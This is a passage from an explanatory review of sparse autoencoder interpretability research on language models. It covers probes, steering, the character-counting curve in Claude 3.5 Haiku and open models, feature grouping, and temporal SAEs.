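The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the partly random ones could still learn a lot. One kind had fixed directions but a trained encoder, and the encoder determines when each dimension is active, which is what the label describes. Another kind let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. Random directions start out nearly perpendicular to a target, so turning that far can bring their cosine with it to 0.6. The results from the third kind, which had a random encoder, are harder to explain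 this way. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the measures can't be used to establish that a dictionary is meaningful, and the results support this better than they support the claim that SAEs learn nothing.

### Compared with a simple probe

A researcher who already has labels could train a probe instead of an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which SAEs generalised poorly to new tasks or did badly in applications. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that SAE directions in vision models are often no cleaner than those of linear probes, although in theory they should be. These results fit the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, where SAE features did no better than single neurons at locating a variable. Absorption is one likely reason. If a Friday dimension activates in place of the weekday dimension on Fridays, and all seven days are equally common, the weekday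 dimension misses one mention in seven, while a probe can learn to include Fridays.

The evidence on steering has shifted in favour of SAEs. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, even simple baselines beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the automatic labels were the problem and replaced them with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated each dimension as a probe that predicts a tag when the dimension is active on enough of a post's tokens, and kept the 50 best matches per site. To steer Gemma 2 9B, they fixed a dimension at a high value on every token.

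GPT-4o rated the replies for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. At several sites, the SAE dimensions did about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but they scored lower than asking for the concept in the prompt.

The improvement came from choosing better dimensions as well as from better labels. The dimensions that the new method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their old automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each dimension separately, whereas AxBench used one setting for all. Their method needs thousands of tagged posts, which are also enough to compute a difference of centroids. Comparing the two methods on the same tags would show whether the SAE adds anything once labels exist.

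### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which labels to collect. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, lines could hold 50 characters and the current one had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten characters including its space, so the model should start a new line. To do so, it has to track the number of characters in the line so far, the line width and the length of the next word, although it receives only tokens.

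The researchers first tried probes and patching, without much success, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with a dictionary of 10 million features. To see what the features did, they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and plotted each feature's average activity against the character count.

Ten features stood out, each active over a range of character counts in a line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, with wider ranges later in the line. Two were active at once for most counts. Averaging the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150 gave a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95% of its variation. The ten features alone reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks.

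It is hard to tell the count from any one of these features. For example, when a feature that peaks at 45 characters is at half strength, the count could be 39 or 51, and only the neighbouring features can distinguish the two. A linear probe for the count reached an *R*² of 0.985, which could easily have misled the researchers into thinking that the model stores the count along a straight line.

Interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Erasing the six-dimensional subspace that contains it greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Within that subspace, replacing the average activation for the current count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

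### Why the count needs a curve

The model finds the space left by comparing the count with the line width, which the token at the end of each line encodes on a similar curve. Certain attention heads twist one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A simplified version with flat circles shows why this works. Put both quantities on a circle at 2 degrees per character, and let the head rotate the count by a further 10 degrees. The dot product of the two is then

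cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

The head's score is highest when five characters remain, whether the line holds 50 characters or 100. If the character count and the line length were represented along straight lines instead, the head could only multiply them. The score would then be 45 × 50 = 2,250 near the end of the short line and 50 × 100 = 5,000 halfway along the long one, so a high score wouldn't mean that the line was nearly full.

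A single head's output is similar at 5 and 17 characters remaining, so one head isn't enough to determine the space left on the line. Other heads use different offsets, and their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve for the space left. Late in the model, the space left and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

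The researchers also used this account to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads sometimes attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. When the researchers put "@@" into the middle of ordinary prose, it drew those heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were nearly all related to code.

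Splitting occurred here as well, with three features covering roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters. One responded at all line widths, one mainly on wide lines and one mainly near the end of the line. Yet dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line gives the features a fixed point to start from. A ring of weekdays has no starting point, which may be why Bhalla and colleagues expect less agreement between dictionaries there.

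Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but the researchers could not tell from the top examples what each one did. They could tell the features apart only after plotting them against known counts.

### The counting curve in open models

Several open models have a similar curve, according to T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). This reproduction used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and trained a linear probe for the count at each layer:

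| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer for the probe | *R*² there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.363 |

Pythia 410M did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has more parameters, so size isn't the main factor. The T-Tech researchers suggest that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters. The count was easiest to read several layers later than it was in Claude, and three dimensions usually accounted for over 93% of the variation between average activations.

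The reproduction confirms the curve but not the mechanism. It uses only one line width, so the space left is always 150 minus the count, and no analysis could separate the two quantities or show a head comparing them. The reproduction also includes no interventions.

Public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B contained dimensions tuned to particular positions in a line. One in Llama peaked about 62 characters into the line, and one in Gemma at about 69. The peaks of the top 20 dimensions covered almost the whole line. The automatic labels for these dimensions were often plausible but described something other than position. Such dimensions are hard to label automatically because passages 62 characters into a line may have no word or topic in common, and the character count doesn't appear in the text.

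### Finding the whole family

Bhalla and colleagues found the same fragmentation in Llama 3.1 8B for other concepts, such as years, colours and days. They trained five kinds of SAE and counted how many learned dimensions it took to rebuild each concept's curve. The SAEs spread each curve over many more dimensions than it occupies, some tied to one region and some overlapping, which Bhalla and colleagues call *dilution*. For years, some dimensions followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others followed the decade, so neither kind identifies a year on its own.

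A researcher therefore needs a way to find the dimensions that belong together. Engels and colleagues had found the weekday ring by grouping directions with similar cosines, but Bhalla and colleagues show that this can fail, since two perpendicular directions can span a ring between them. They looked instead at which dimensions are active together or take turns. Let *s*ᵢ be +1 when dimension *i* is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit

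P(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ*J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ*f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

The numbers *f*ᵢ account for how often each dimension is active. A large positive *J*ᵢⱼ means that two dimensions tend to be active together, and a large negative one means that they tend not to be, as with possible dimensions for Monday and Thursday. A group of dimensions with strong links of either sign may form one curve. The method found known groups for temperature and colours, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because many dimensions contribute to more than one concept, which blurs the groups.

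### The independence assumption

Line position changes at every token, but many temporal and procedural categories last for a sentence or a page. In Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), *Priors in Time*, the authors argue that standard SAEs have the wrong assumptions for these. The loss for a text is a sum over its tokens, and minimising a sum of penalties is equivalent to maximising a product of probabilities. The sparsity penalty therefore amounts to the prior

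P(*z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₜ) ∝ e^(−λ|*z*₁|) × e^(−λ|*z*₂|) × … × e^(−λ|*z*ₜ|)

where *z*ₜ is now the whole list of strengths at token *t* and |*z*ₜ| is their sum. A product of this form treats the tokens as independent. Under this prior, a dimension that is active at one token is no more likely to be active at the next, and the expected number of active dimensions is the same at the fifth token as at the five-hundredth.

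Activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B fit neither assumption. The number of dimensions over which they varied grew steadily through a text. The preceding 500 activations also accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one, whereas 500 random directions would account for about 22% in Gemma and 12% in Llama.

A prior favors some solutions without ruling out others, so a standard SAE can still learn a dimension that stays active for a whole paragraph. But training doesn't favor such a dimension if using a different set of dimensions at each word gives a lower loss. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this contributes to feature splitting.

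The *Temporal SAE* divides each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts as much of the activation as it can from earlier tokens, which gives the *predictable* part. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder, the *novel* part, and the sparsity penalty applies only to this part. In Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained about as much variance as the best standard SAEs (73% compared with 72% on stories).

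To see what each part captured, the researchers divided the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing components with equal energy. They then compared these with the codes, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between tokens:

| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Temporal SAE, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal SAE, novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

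In 50 synthetic stories with clear event changes, the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events. Standard SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word, for example putting every "and" together.

The researchers also tested sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. Groupings of standard SAE codes followed the misleading first reading, while the predictable codes linked the words according to the correct reading. The predictable codes also had nearly the same pattern of similarities as in unambiguous sentences such as "The sailors man the boat".

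The story results need one more control, a running average of standard SAE strengths. The predictable part is built from a weighted average of earlier tokens, so it would change slowly whatever it encoded. The running average would also change slowly and might form blocks that match the events. If it matched them equally well, the attention layer would be adding little. The predictable part also has no sparsity penalty, so many of its dimensions may be active at once, which would make them harder to name one by one.

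### Naming dates, tasks and steps

A label such as "Friday" or "the 1990s" probably describes one piece of a curve. Before accepting the label, a researcher can run a series of successive dates through the model and plot every dimension's strength against the date, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. Steering should then adjust all the dimensions that represent the curve together. Turning up a "Thursday" dimension while the "Monday" one stays active would push the activation off the ring formed by the days of the week, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single dimensions often works badly.

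The independence assumption affects procedural categories more directly. Suppose a model spends 30 tokens on a subtraction. A dimension for subtraction would incur the sparsity penalty at all 30, so an SAE may instead represent those tokens with separate dimensions for "minus", "take away" and "left". The top examples for each dimension would then suggest a word rather than an operation. The clusters that Lippl and colleagues labelled in reasoning texts carried a similar risk.

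A researcher could check a supposed subtraction dimension by marking where each operation begins and ends in solutions with varied wording. The dimension should stay active throughout the subtraction, including at words such as "the" and "so", and be inactive at "left" in "turn left at the bank", where the word has nothing to do with subtraction. If no single dimension does this, a group of dimensions might. The researcher could also easily train a probe on the same marked tokens. There is little reason to prefer the group for detection unless it detects subtraction in new wordings better than the probe does.
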